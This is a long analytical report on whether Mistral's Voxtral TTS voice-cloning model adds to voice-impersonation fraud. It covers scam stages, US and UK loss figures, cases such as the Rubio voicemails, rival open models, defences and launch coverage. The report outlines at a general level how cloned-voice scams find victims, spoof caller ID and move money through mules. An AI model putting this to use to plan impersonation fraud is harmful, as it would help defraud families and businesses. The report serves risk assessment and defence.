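The name on an account may also be wrong, because criminals can pay with a stolen card or use someone else's API key. In October 2026, Bartlett's newsletter warned that a release of LiteLLM, a program developers use to connect to AI models, contained software for stealing credentials. The release was online for about two hours, and Bartlett advised anyone affected to replace every key their computer could reach. A thief who got a Mistral key this way could clone voices under the victim's account until somebody noticed.

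Resellers add another company between Mistral and the person making the clone. Opper, which gives developers access to models from several companies, sells cloning on Mistral's March model as a paid feature. Opper's *Create a custom voice (clone)* states that Opper does not store the reference audio. Mistral may see only Opper's account, and would then need Opper's help to find the customer responsible. Cutting off Opper's access would stop that customer but also affect everyone else who uses the model through Opper.

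Account controls work best against people who are careless or who misuse a service under their own names. They can also stop a known offender from continuing on the same account, but they do not apply to the public weights.

### Voxtral 3 and the end of public downloads

Mistral stopped publishing weights for its voice models with Voxtral 3 in October 2026. According to Bartlett, the family's text-to-speech model, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, is available only through the API, at $13 per million characters, down from $16 for the March model.

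Mistral also offers Voxtral 3 for "self-deployment". Le Recul explains that companies have to contact Mistral's sales team to run the full set of models on their own servers. Private copies therefore exist, but Mistral can choose who receives them and make each customer sign a contract.

Mistral promotes the new family as a way for organisations to control where they process audio and whether they retain conversations, and has not given safety as the reason for the change. That control protects callers' privacy but can also remove evidence. If a dishonest employee used a private copy to clone a manager's voice, Mistral would have no record of the request, and the employer would have one only if it had chosen to keep it.

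Keeping the weights private gives Mistral more control than it had in March. If Mistral adds a watermark or a consent check to the hosted service, customers cannot remove it from the software. Mistral can also withdraw the model with only one month's notice, because all four Voxtral 3 models are still in preview.

The new model is also more capable, which makes these controls more important. The March version accepted no separate instructions about emotion. According to Mistral's *Voice*, Voxtral Mini TTS 3 accepts 34 emotion tags and two for pace, and customers can use them with cloned voices. A few seconds of relaxed speech may now be enough to imitate someone in distress convincingly, though Mistral has not published a test of this.

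Mistral has also packaged the model with software for live telephone conversations. A customer can connect the package to an existing phone system, and a language model supplies the replies. In March, a developer had to assemble these parts separately. According to Le Recul, Mistral advertises a response time of under a second and charges $0.04 a minute.

Pro Voice, the premium form of cloning, needs 30 minutes of audio. This requirement protects most private individuals, who have not published that much clear speech, but offers little protection to politicians, podcasters or executives who speak at public events. Mistral's technical reference labels each saved voice "ivc" or "pvc", which probably stand for instant and professional voice cloning, and has no consent field for either.

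## How voice scams work, and what this model adds to them

A cloned voice can make a caller sound like someone the victim knows. The scammer still has to find a victim, tell a believable story and collect the money. The downloadable version of Voxtral TTS cannot clone voices as released, and other free models can already do so on a private computer. So Voxtral TTS probably adds little to what scammers could already do.

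### The stages of a voice scam

A scam that uses cloning has five stages: choosing a victim, obtaining a voice sample, making the call, creating urgency and collecting the money.

Some scammers research their victims before calling. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes impostors who use social media, data breaches and earlier scams to make their approach sound genuine. Others contact thousands of people and see who responds. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen victims before a human takes over. Cloning helps with neither method. The chatbots need a synthetic voice, but it doesn't have to sound like a particular person.

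Only scams that use cloning need a voice sample. The scammer has to find two people who know each other and a recording of one of them, often from social media. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with software-written summaries of news reports. One entry, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Silent Call Phone Scams in France* (2026), describes scammers who make silent calls, record whoever answers and then use a clone of that voice to ask the person's contacts for money. This is plausible, but someone who says only "Hello? Who is this?" gives barely enough speech for a clone. Many silent calls have other purposes, such as checking that a number is in use.

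Cloning helps most during the call. A scammer posing as a grandson used to need an excuse for sounding wrong, such as tears or a bad line, and a good clone removes that need. To make the call appear to come from the grandson's phone, the scammer still needs caller ID spoofing, which fakes the number on the recipient's screen and which Europol calls a major enabler of fraud. Criminals can also exploit a real phone. In Brazil, they copied the phone of the actress Drica Moraes and sent fake voice messages to her WhatsApp contacts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Voice Used in Scam Targeting Drica Moraes' Contacts* (2026). If the messages came from her own account, her contacts had a reason to trust them before hearing the voice.

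Urgency comes mainly from the story, which may involve an arrest, a car crash or a threatened bank account. A familiar voice makes the story more frightening, even if it says little. Gadget Review's *AI Scammers Clone Daughter's Voice, Mother Wires $5,400 in Fake Kidnapping* describes a caller who kept a mother on the phone for five hours, ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. The caller occasionally played clips of what sounded like her daughter crying.

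Voice cloning usually doesn't help a scammer collect the money, except when a company accepts spoken payment instructions and a clone of the right manager's voice could authorise the transfer. The scammer needs an account that can receive a transfer, or a victim willing to pay in cryptocurrency, and then a way to move the money before a bank freezes it. Many gangs rely on money mules, people who let criminals use their bank accounts. UK Finance counted 12,438 mules whose activity its members and the police disrupted in 2025.

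Cloning is therefore most useful when the victim already knows the voice, as with a relative, a boss or a lawyer. It adds nothing to a call from a fake bank employee, because customers rarely know what their bank's staff sound like.

### Official figures on impostor fraud

People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. Nearly one in three fraud reports to the agency were about impostors. Many of these scams involve no voice. FTC (2026) links a 40% rise in reports of government impostors partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

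The table compares these losses with figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and from UK Finance. IC3's figures come from people who reported a crime, and UK Finance's come from banks, so the totals are not directly comparable.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Losses tied to cloned voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All impostor scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | Up nearly 20% | No figure |
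| Business impostors (FTC) | Nearly $1 billion | Up from $866 million | No figure |
| Government impostors (FTC) | About $920 million | Up from $789 million | No figure |
| Business email compromise (FBI) | About $3 billion | Not given here | No separate figure; about $30 million involved AI |
| Family "distress scams" mentioning AI (FBI) | More than $5 million | First year of AI tracking | More than $5 million |
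| Bank and police impostors (UK Finance) | £55.5 million | Down 18% | No figure |
| Other impostors (UK Finance) | £36.9 million | Down 1% | No figure |
| CEO fraud (UK Finance) | £5.6 million | Down 53% | No figure |

The FBI tracked AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that. Distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for more than $5 million. As a share of the AI-related losses, and of the $20.877 billion in losses from all the crimes people reported to the FBI, that is:

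5 / 893 ≈ 0.6%

5 / 20,877 ≈ 0.02%

Criminals also use cloned voices in other categories of fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a real or imitated company email account to redirect a payment. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes follow-up calls in which an executive's cloned voice repeats the written instruction. AI-related losses were about 1% of all losses from business email compromise, but they include cases where AI only wrote the emails. Some investment scams use imitations of celebrities' voices, again alongside other uses of AI.

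Actual losses from cloned voices are probably much higher than the reported $5 million. The FBI applies its AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, and a victim who believed the voice may never suspect a clone. An official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said that reported losses are just a fraction of actual losses. But a victim who has read about cloning may also mistake a human actor for a clone, which would inflate the reported figure. If actual losses from cloned distress calls were 20 times the reported sum, they would come to $100 million, or about 3% of the impostor losses reported to the FTC, a figure that is also too low.

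British losses to bank and police impostors fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, while cloning tools became better and cheaper. This is some evidence that cloning has not set off a general wave of impersonation fraud. Scammers in Britain and the United States can use the same software, so its availability alone can't explain why losses fell in Britain and rose in the United States.

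There are reasons to be cautious about the British decline. UK Finance doesn't mention callers posing as relatives in any of its eight scam categories, so family-emergency scams could be growing unnoticed. Scammers may also be making more attempts while banks stop more of them. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. The share of losses from scams that began by phone or text fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. But the share from scams with no known starting point rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, which could account for much of that fall.

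UK Finance also reports that fraud in telephone banking fell by 53%, to £7.9 million. It calls voice recognition software an effective tool against this fraud, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone. So although clones have passed speaker verification in laboratory tests, this has not yet led to rising losses at British banks.

According to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, recorded fraud across Europe rose by almost 70% in 2025, and Interpol expects AI to drive further growth. That figure covers all types of fraud, so it does not measure how often criminals clone voices.

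### Three cases of voice impersonation

In the summer of 2025, someone impersonated the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, in AI-generated voicemails. Citing a senior official and a State Department cable dated 3 July, Goldman (2025) reported in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI* that the messages went to foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The sender reportedly wanted sensitive information or access to accounts. There is no public evidence that the messages fooled anyone.

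Goldman lists ElevenLabs, Speechify and Respeecher as services that can clone a voice from 15 to 30 seconds of speech, but does not identify the tool used to make the voicemails. It cannot have been Voxtral TTS, which came out eight months later. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Goldman that the attempt failed because it did not catch anyone at a vulnerable moment, not because it was badly made. The recipients may also have been unusually hard to fool because they had staff who could check a strange message with the State Department.

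In 2024, a caller who sounded like Jay Shooster, an American consumer protection lawyer, told Shooster's father that his son was under arrest after a drunk-driving accident and asked for $30,000 in bail. According to The Decoder, the father nearly paid, although Shooster had warned the family about this kind of scam. Shooster suspects that the scammers copied his voice from about 15 seconds of a television interview. His guess is reasonable, but the public account appears to rest on the family's experience rather than a recording or a confession, and it doesn't identify any tool.

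A case in São Paulo involved much larger losses. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Lawyer Voice Cloning Used in Major Fraud Scheme in São Paulo* (2026), a group cloned lawyers' voices and persuaded at least 12 people to transfer about R$10 million over six months. Police arrested several suspects. Lawyers are useful to imitate because their clients already expect to hear from them about money and deadlines. The OECD's summary does not name the software, but it is dated 19 May 2026, so the fraud probably started around November 2025 or earlier, before Voxtral TTS existed.

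Even a large investigation may leave the role of cloning unclear. In 2025, US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme in which callers posed as grandchildren in trouble (*25 Canadians charged in Vermont in connection with 'grandparent scam' targeting elderly*, 2025). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incident reports, lists losses of $21 million across 46 states and describes the use of voice cloning as alleged. Grandparent scams existed before convincing voice clones, so the callers could have used their own voices.

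### Reported crimes involving Voxtral TTS

No public report appears to describe a crime involving Voxtral TTS. This is only weak evidence that criminals have avoided it, because a scam leaves few clues about which model produced the voice. Most victims have no recording, and those who kept a voice message would need a detector that recognises this particular model. Investigators also tend to trace payments and phone numbers rather than software.

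Suppose that 1 scam call in 10,000 leads to a public report naming the cloning tool. The probability that 1,000 calls made with Voxtral TTS would produce no such report is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

Even 1,000 scam calls would therefore probably leave no public trace of the model. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess, but the best-known cases suggest that tools are rarely identified. Even after the Rubio impersonation drew the State Department's attention, no one publicly named the tool used.

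The FBI and FTC figures for 2025 end about three months before the model's release, so they cannot include any crime committed with it. The 2026 figures could include such crimes, but readers will not be able to tell unless the agencies begin to record which tools criminals use.

### Other tools available to scammers

Criminals had access to voice cloning long before March 2026. Recorded Future's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023) found people selling cloning tools on Telegram by May 2023. Buyers did not have to install a model themselves.

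The closest legal alternative to Voxtral TTS is Qwen3-TTS, which Alibaba's Qwen Team published in January 2026. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) gives the same minimum clip length, three seconds. The team released the models with the components that turn recordings into codes, so the download can clone new voices.

| | Voxtral TTS download | Voxtral TTS hosted service | Qwen3-TTS download |
|---|---|---|---|
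| Clones a new voice | No, as released | Yes | Yes |
| Needs an account with the developer | No | Yes | No |
| Developer can cut off a user | No | Yes | No |
| Size of the model | 8 GB | Nothing to download | About 2.5 or 4.5 GB |
| Languages | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Terms | Non-commercial licence | Contract that bans impersonation | Apache 2.0 |

Qwen3-TTS is easy to use. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, the developer Willison cloned a voice with a free demo in a web browser. He concluded that anyone with a suitable graphics card, or just a browser, could now clone voices. People could therefore already copy a voice without paying or signing a contract two months before Voxtral TTS came out.

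In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026), another developer, describes cloning a voice from 28 seconds of a conference talk, a more realistic sample than a studio recording. Ronacher called the copy halfway convincing and thought it would not be hard to fool a grandmother with such a copy on a poor phone line. This is one person's opinion of one clone, and Ronacher did not test it on listeners.

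Newer open models may cope better with poor recordings. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a paper on a later Qwen model, compares several systems on clips with background noise or echo. On noisy clips, Qwen3-TTS scored 65.6% for speaker similarity, while Dots.TTS, another open model, scored 76.7%. Scammers often have to use clips recorded in a kitchen or on a street, so better handling of noise matters more to them than a better score on studio speech. Voxtral TTS's default setting suits high-quality audio, so it has no obvious advantage with poor recordings.

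The choice among modern cloning tools may not matter much. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested four open models (Qwen3-TTS, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS) on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of model. Qwen3-TTS produced the most intelligible speech but did worse on prosody, the rhythm and melody of a voice. The study did not include Voxtral TTS, but its results suggest that having one more good model matters less to a scammer than the quality of the clip or the emotion the voice needs to convey.

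### Cost, speed and languages

Generating speech costs almost nothing compared with the sums that scammers ask for. At 150 words a minute, English speech uses about 900 characters, including spaces. At Mistral's launch price of $0.016 per 1,000 characters, a minute costs:

900 / 1,000 × $0.016 = $0.0144, or about 1.4 cents

Voicing a three-minute script costs about 4.3 cents, and voicing 1,000 of them costs $43. The $5,400 that the mother sent in the fake kidnapping would pay for 125,000 of them, so a free download would save a scammer very little. The callers' time costs far more, since 1,000 three-minute conversations take 50 hours even if every victim answers immediately.

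Cheap synthetic speech could matter more in automated calls, where software replaces human callers. One of the preset voices in the Voxtral download would be enough, and the scammer would not need an account. This is a more direct use of the public files than cloning. But scammers can also get ready-made voices from Qwen3-TTS and many older text-to-speech programs.

Speed does not set Voxtral TTS apart either. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3-TTS can produce its first piece of audio in 97 milliseconds, close to the 70 milliseconds of processing time that Mistral advertises for its model. The two teams tested under different conditions, and a listener would hardly notice the difference. Many scams don't need fast generation. The voicemails in the Rubio case and the crying in the fake kidnapping could have been prepared in advance.

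Language coverage is a better reason to think that Voxtral TTS might add something to voice scams. It speaks Arabic, Hindi and Dutch, which are not among the ten languages of Qwen3-TTS. Its clones did well in Arabic and Hindi in Mistral's own listening test. Those two languages each have hundreds of millions of speakers, some of whom may have heard fewer warnings about cloned voices than English speakers have.

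XTTS-v2 and the multilingual version of Chatterbox also clone voices in Arabic and Hindi and are free to download, which reduces the advantage of Voxtral TTS. Voxtral TTS may sound better than both, but Mistral's paper compares its clones only with those from ElevenLabs. A scammer who wants Voxtral's quality in Hindi has to use the hosted service, which requires an account that Mistral can close.

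### How much risk the model adds

Added risk is the harm that follows a release minus the harm that would have happened without it. It comes from people who could not have cloned a voice otherwise and from people who switch from another tool and become more successful.

Suppose 100 scammers clone voices with Voxtral TTS and make 100 calls each. Without it, 95 of them would have used another tool and 5 would have given up. If 2% of calls succeed with any tool, the model increases the number of victims from 190 to 200. If Voxtral's better voices raised the success rate to 2.2%, there would be 220 victims, 30 more than without the model. Of those 30, 19 would come from the scammers who switched tools and 11 from those who would have given up.

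These numbers are invented, but they show how a new model can add risk even when alternatives exist. A small improvement in quality, spread over many calls, can do more harm than a few new criminals. The argument for a low added risk therefore depends on the improvement being small. Baroudi and colleagues' results support that, as does the fact that a clone helps with only one or two stages of a scam, which don't include finding a victim or supplying a bank account.

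The hosted service could slightly reduce harm if it attracted scammers who would otherwise have run Qwen3-TTS privately. It leaves records that the police can request, though few careful criminals are likely to use it for that reason.

One objection is that every developer can use this argument. Alibaba could have cited XTTS-v2 when it released Qwen3-TTS, and the next company can cite Qwen3-TTS. Each release may add little, but together they make cloning cheap, good and impossible to withdraw. This objection is sound, and it is a reason to set common rules for the whole industry instead of judging each model against earlier ones. It applies less strongly to Voxtral TTS than to Qwen3-TTS, because Mistral withheld the encoder and so did not release a complete cloning tool for free.

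If someone built a reliable replacement for the encoder, Voxtral TTS would become another private cloning tool, possibly the best free one in some languages. But most people who wanted to clone an English or French voice would already have a simpler option. The added risk is probably small overall, though Arabic and Hindi are the most likely exceptions.

### Defences that do not depend on the voice

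A person who receives an alarming call can hang up and call the supposed caller on a number they already have. This helps because cloning someone's voice doesn't let a scammer answer that person's phone. The FTC similarly advises people who get toll messages to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real.

SecureWorld disagrees and argues that calling back on a "known" number is no longer a reliable check. That is true if the number came from the suspicious message, or if criminals control the real person's phone, as they apparently did with Moraes's. The argument is weaker for a number from a staff directory or the back of a bank card, because a criminal would have to take over the phone line as well as copy the voice. A more common problem is that the real person doesn't pick up. The victim can then try another relative, or the police station or hospital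 in the caller's story, using a number they have looked up themselves.

A family code word helps when nobody can reach the real person. The family agrees on a word that has never appeared online, and a relative who asks for money in an emergency has to give it. The FBI recommended this in December 2024. A code word works however good the clone is, because cloning a voice doesn't reveal the word. But people may forget it, or be too frightened to ask for it. There seems to be little published evidence on how families use code words in real calls, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

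Companies can require a second person to approve large payments and changes to bank details. If a fake call persuades one employee in ten, it will persuade two employees who judge it independently only once in a hundred attempts. The second approval adds almost no protection if the second person just asks the first whether the request is genuine. The second person should contact the manager or supplier separately, and the company should tell employees they won't be punished for delaying an urgent request from the boss.

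Hardware security keys protect against scams that aim to get into accounts, but they do not stop an employee from making a payment that they believe is legitimate. Aviad Mizrachi of the security company Frontegg recommended the keys to Goldman after the Rubio case, because a scammer can use a voice to persuade someone to read out a password or code but not to reproduce a physical device.

The best evidence that defences of this kind work is indirect and comes from Britain. UK Finance says the fall in bank and police impersonation is probably due to public campaigns and warnings that appear while a customer is making a payment. It also points to confirmation of payee, in which a bank checks whether the name a customer enters matches the receiving account. None of these measures requires anyone to judge a voice. But UK Finance represents the banks that pay for them, and nobody ran a controlled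 trial. Some criminals may have moved to other scams, since losses to investment scams rose by 40% in the same year.

General warnings have limits, as the Shooster family found. To act on one, a frightened person has to remember that voices can be cloned, whereas an agreed procedure gives them something specific to do. In June 2026 the FTC and its partners launched something in between, a campaign called Never Ever that lists things real agencies and businesses never do. For example, the FTC never tells people to transfer money, so a caller who claims to be from the FTC and does so is a fake, whatever the voice sounds like.

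Bank staff can also step in, even when the victim believes the scammer. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to recognise customers who may be paying a criminal and to call the police. UK Finance credits the scheme with 12,034 emergency calls and £58.8 million in prevented losses in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. The scheme covers many kinds of fraud, including fraud by rogue builders, and it can't help a customer who pays through an app at home.

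Speed matters once the money has gone. The FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers in 2025 and froze 58% of it, according to PPC Land. In Britain, victims of bank and police impersonation got back 80% of their losses that year, while victims of CEO fraud got back 20%. A company therefore has more reason than most individuals to check a request before it pays.

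## How the press, developers and security specialists reacted

Press coverage of Voxtral TTS was mostly about its sound quality, its price and its rivalry with ElevenLabs. VentureBeat, SiliconANGLE, The Decoder and Slator reported on the model without mentioning fraud. Developers were more likely to complain that the download could not clone new voices and that its licence ruled out commercial use. No voice-security company, fraud researcher, consumer group or public body appears to have commented on the model by name.

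### Launch coverage

A long VentureBeat report described the launch as part of a competition for corporate customers. ElevenLabs and IBM had announced a partnership the same week, and ElevenLabs' subscriptions cost from about $5 to more than $1,300 a month. According to VentureBeat, Mistral was offering companies a voice model they could own rather than rent.

The licence for the public download of Voxtral TTS excludes commercial use, and Mistral left out the encoder that a company would need to create its own voice. VentureBeat mentioned neither restriction. The table compares its report with three others.

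| Outlet | Term for the model | Account of the download | Mention of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Open-weight | Full weights | None |
| SiliconANGLE | Open-weights and open-source | Comes with several reference voices | None |
| The Decoder | Open-weight | An open-weights version is on Hugging Face | None |
| Slator | Open-weight | Fixed voices only, no commercial use | None |

SiliconANGLE mentioned the reference voices but not that the download was limited to them. It also wrote that the model "can be trained" to clone a voice from three seconds of audio, although Voxtral TTS clones voices without further training. Slator was the only one of the four to explain both restrictions. Its report came out at least a week after the launch, so its writers had more time to read Mistral's documentation.

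Other outlets called the model open source, including Dataconomy in *Mistral unveils open source TTS model for voice agents* (2026). TechCrunch's headline described "an open-source enterprise text-to-speech model", but an enterprise can't use the free version in its business. OODA Loop's *Mistral releases a new open source model for speech generation* excerpts the TechCrunch report. Dataconomy and TechCrunch both quoted Mistral's Pierre Stock, who said the model could fit on a smartwatch and cost a fraction of anything else on the market.

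Reporters may have left out fraud because Mistral presented the model as a product for businesses and voice cloning was no longer new in 2026. Machine Herald's *Mistral Releases Voxtral TTS* (2026) was one of the few launch-week articles to raise the question of what safeguards the model had. The site credits the article to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model.

### False claims about the download

Some smaller sites went further than the main launch reports and told readers that they could clone voices on their own computers, although trying this with the public files would have produced an error message. ToolHalla, which reviews hardware for running AI, listed "Voice cloning without upload" among the model's advantages and said that it would work "entirely offline". MindStudio's *Run Mistral's TTS Locally* introduced Voxtral TTS as a local model that "actually clones voices".

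Enterprise DNA, a training company, wrongly gave the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The writer may have confused Voxtral TTS with Mistral's earlier Voxtral models, which have that licence. This error could do more harm than the false claim about cloning. A business would soon notice that cloning failed, but it could use the preset voices for months without realising it was breaching the licence.

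Mistral made such mistakes easy. In the FAQ on its speech product page, it invites readers to "download open weights to self-host" and confirms that Voxtral TTS can copy a speaker from a three-second sample. Both answers are true, but a reader would naturally assume that the downloaded model can copy voices this way.

### Mistral's case for open weights

Stock gave VentureBeat two main reasons for publishing a model's weights. One was that when software is cheap and open, "people adopt it and people build on it". The other was control over data. VentureBeat linked the second to European unease about relying on American technology and reported that the EU gets more than 80% of its digital services from foreign providers.

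Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, argued more broadly for open weights on the podcast Latent Space, in an episode called *Mistral: Voxtral TTS, Forge, Leanstral, & what's next for Mistral 4* (2026). Lample had worked at Meta on LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta shared with researchers. Before that release, he said, universities had found it impossible to work on large language models because they had none to study. Once they did, outsiders developed methods such as direct preference optimization, which Mistral later used to train Voxtral TTS. Mistral has therefore benefited from other companies' openness.

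Lample also objected to a world in which the best models stay behind closed doors and a few companies decide who may use them, calling it "a scary future". This argument is about power as well as science, and it applies to voice models as much as to chatbots. It does not explain why Mistral left out the encoder in March or published no weights for Voxtral 3 in October. When one of the hosts, swyx, asked what the "decision factor" was, apparently for releasing weights, Lample called it a good question but did not answer it.

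The same host later raised voice cloning and gave the example of copying a famous person. Pavan Kumar Reddy, who leads Mistral's audio research, answered that the main use would be companies that want a distinctive voice. He said a healthcare assistant, for example, should sound more empathetic than a customer support agent. Reddy mentioned that companies have their own safety considerations but did not discuss impersonation.

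### Developers' complaints

According to Slator, early reactions from developers on Reddit and similar forums focused on the limits of the public release, above all the lack of full voice customization. Users also discussed the non-commercial licence, and some doubted Mistral's comparisons with ElevenLabs. Slator summarised these reactions without quoting or counting them, so its report is weak evidence of how common each complaint was.

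About a month after the launch, the model's discussion page on Hugging Face listed 21 open threads with just under 60 comments in total. The busiest, "Why not open source", had 16 comments and 12 thumbs-up. "Reference audio / Voice cloning not working?" had 10 comments, and "How to make new voices?" had 3. Together, these three threads accounted for about half of the comments.

Most of the others were about ordinary technical problems. People asked for Turkish and for more Dutch voices, had trouble installing the software, or found that the model spoke too fast. One user thought the German male voice sounded Austrian, and another complained in French that the official demo required paid credits. None of the 21 titles mentions scams, consent or impersonation, but this is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks because people who visit this page mostly want to get the model working.

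One thread had a proposal for getting around the 20-voice limit. Its title refers to "SLERP", or spherical linear interpolation, which blends two lists of numbers by moving gradually from one to the other, and asks whether this could produce 3.2 billion voices. Twenty presets can form 190 pairs:

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

If each pair allowed 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) blending positions, the total would be about 3.19 billion, which may be where the figure comes from. Most neighbouring blends would sound identical, so there would be far fewer recognisably different voices. Blending could give a game developer new character voices, but it is a poor way to imitate a particular person because the result always lies between two of Mistral's speakers.

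On Voxtral TTS's Hugging Face page, 31 users had asked for an outside provider to host the model, but none did. Other developers recommended competing models. One, duarteocarmo, preferred Qwen3-TTS because it supports cloning, and praised its Apache 2.0 licence for letting people do "whatever we want with it", but added "(beware)" without explaining the danger.

These complaints are mostly accurate. The developers had tried to use the files, so they learned about the missing encoder from an error message, while many reporters relied on what Mistral had told them. However, the developers were asking for the feature that would be most useful to an impersonator, since a hobbyist narrating a family video and a scammer imitating a relative would need the same component.

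### Security specialists

The closest thing to a specialist warning about Voxtral TTS comes from AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications. Its article *Voxtral TTS Reshapes Enterprise Voice With Open-Weight Speed* names "deepfake calls, political impersonation, and social engineering" (manipulating people into giving away information or access) as the main threats from open distribution. In another article, AI CERTs warned that cloning a voice from a few seconds of audio increases the danger of impersonation, and that support for several languages could help criminals operate across borders.

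These threats are real in principle, but the articles are a poor source on this model. AI CERTs stated that Mistral includes "attribution tokens", which would presumably help trace a recording. It cited no evidence, and Mistral's public documentation describes no such feature. AI CERTs also reported, again without a source, that ElevenLabs had responded to the launch by emphasising its watermarks. AI CERTs has a commercial interest in the subject, since its article ends by recommending its own AI Developer certification.

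Security specialists may have issued no other warnings about Voxtral TTS because they saw no need to comment on one more cloning model, particularly when Qwen3-TTS had already made the same ability freely available. Their silence is not evidence that they consider it safe. General warnings about voice cloning are common, but many were published before Voxtral TTS existed, including the Consumer Reports study of cloning services, which came out a year earlier. Such warnings are relevant to the hosted service but are not reactions to it.

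A security company can become involved before a voice model is widely available, as happened with a 2025 release by the chip company NVIDIA. Shahbuddin (2025) writes in *Pindrop collaborates with NVIDIA to protect against unauthorized voice cloning* that NVIDIA withheld zero-shot cloning from its Riva Magpie model until it had safeguards. Pindrop, which sells software for detecting synthetic voices, got early access to the cloning feature to test the copies and improve its detector.

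Mistral and NVIDIA both kept voice cloning out of a release, but NVIDIA gave a safety reason and involved outside specialists. If Mistral had done the same with Voxtral TTS, detection companies could have received samples of its cloned speech before launch. Pindrop's praise for NVIDIA's approach deserves some caution, because early access also gives Pindrop an advantage over competing detection companies. Shahbuddin's article is about NVIDIA's model, so it is not an endorsement of Mistral's decision.

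### Which arguments fit the download

People who worry about open voice models argue that once the weights are published, no company can refuse a request or close an account. AI CERTs made a version of this argument, writing that enforcement "shifts to implementers", the people who run the model.

This argument is correct for the 20 preset voices, but not for impersonating a chosen person, unless someone builds a reliable substitute for the encoder. For now, it fits Qwen3-TTS much better than Voxtral TTS.

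Both the sites that promised offline cloning and the people who fear it can wrongly assume that the downloaded model is able to clone voices offline. ToolHalla's selling point is that no recording has to leave the user's computer, which would make the download dangerous if it were true.

Supporters of local models argue that these models protect privacy. That is true for someone who wants a private document read aloud, because the compressed copy *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF* can do this in a preset voice without sending anything to Mistral. The argument fails for cloning with the public files, because the user has to upload a recording of the voice, which may be more sensitive than the text. Stock's promise that Mistral sees nothing could still be true for business customers with private copies, if those copies include the encoder.

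Another argument for open weights is that they let defenders study a model. AI CERTs attributes this argument to "some researchers" without naming them. The argument largely holds for Voxtral TTS, but researchers who want to study its cloned speech directly still need the hosted service.

Nobody appears to have publicly defended withholding the encoder as a sensible precaution, though there is a reasonable case for it. Mistral can publish the encoder later if the danger turns out to be small, but it could never withdraw it after publication. But if releasing the encoder would have added little risk because scammers already had Qwen3-TTS, withholding it also prevented little harm. The drawback for honest developers was more certain, since they lost a feature they wanted.

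### The dispute over the word "open"

Developers also objected to Mistral calling the release open. Their case against "open source" is strong, given the ban on commercial use. Mistral mostly wrote "open weights" in its official material, but its staff were less careful when speaking. Stock described the model to VentureBeat as "open source", and Reddy said on Latent Space that it was probably the best open-source model of its kind. Journalists who used the term may have been repeating what Mistral told them.

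"Open weights" is harder to judge because the phrase has no agreed minimum. Mistral published about 96% of the model's parameters, and they work without the rest if the user chooses a preset voice. But the missing 4% is needed for voice cloning, the feature that Mistral advertised most heavily, and few readers would guess that from "open weights". The description is fair for ordinary text-to-speech but misleading for cloning. A sentence on the Hugging Face page stating that the download cannot clone new voices would have prevented most of the confusion.

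The word also covers very different releases from other companies. The table includes Fish Audio's Drama 3, a large text-to-speech model that Bartlett listed in October among downloadable voice models.

| Model | Weights to download | Free commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Yes, with the encoder | Yes |
| Fish Audio Drama 3 | Yes | Only for companies with annual revenue under $500,000 |
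| Voxtral TTS | Yes, without the encoder | No |
| Voxtral Mini TTS 3 | No | No |

Developers choosing software need to know about both restrictions, and they can't learn about either from the label "open". Bartlett's newsletter helpfully gave the licence terms and size of each model on its list.

When Mistral launched Voxtral 3 in October, it said the models were designed for "sovereign deployment", by which it means that customers control where and how the models run. The phrase describes what Mistral sells to businesses more accurately, and it is consistent with Stock's argument about control over data. It leaves out Lample's hope that anyone could use the best models, because a company now needs an agreement with Mistral before it can run Voxtral 3 itself.
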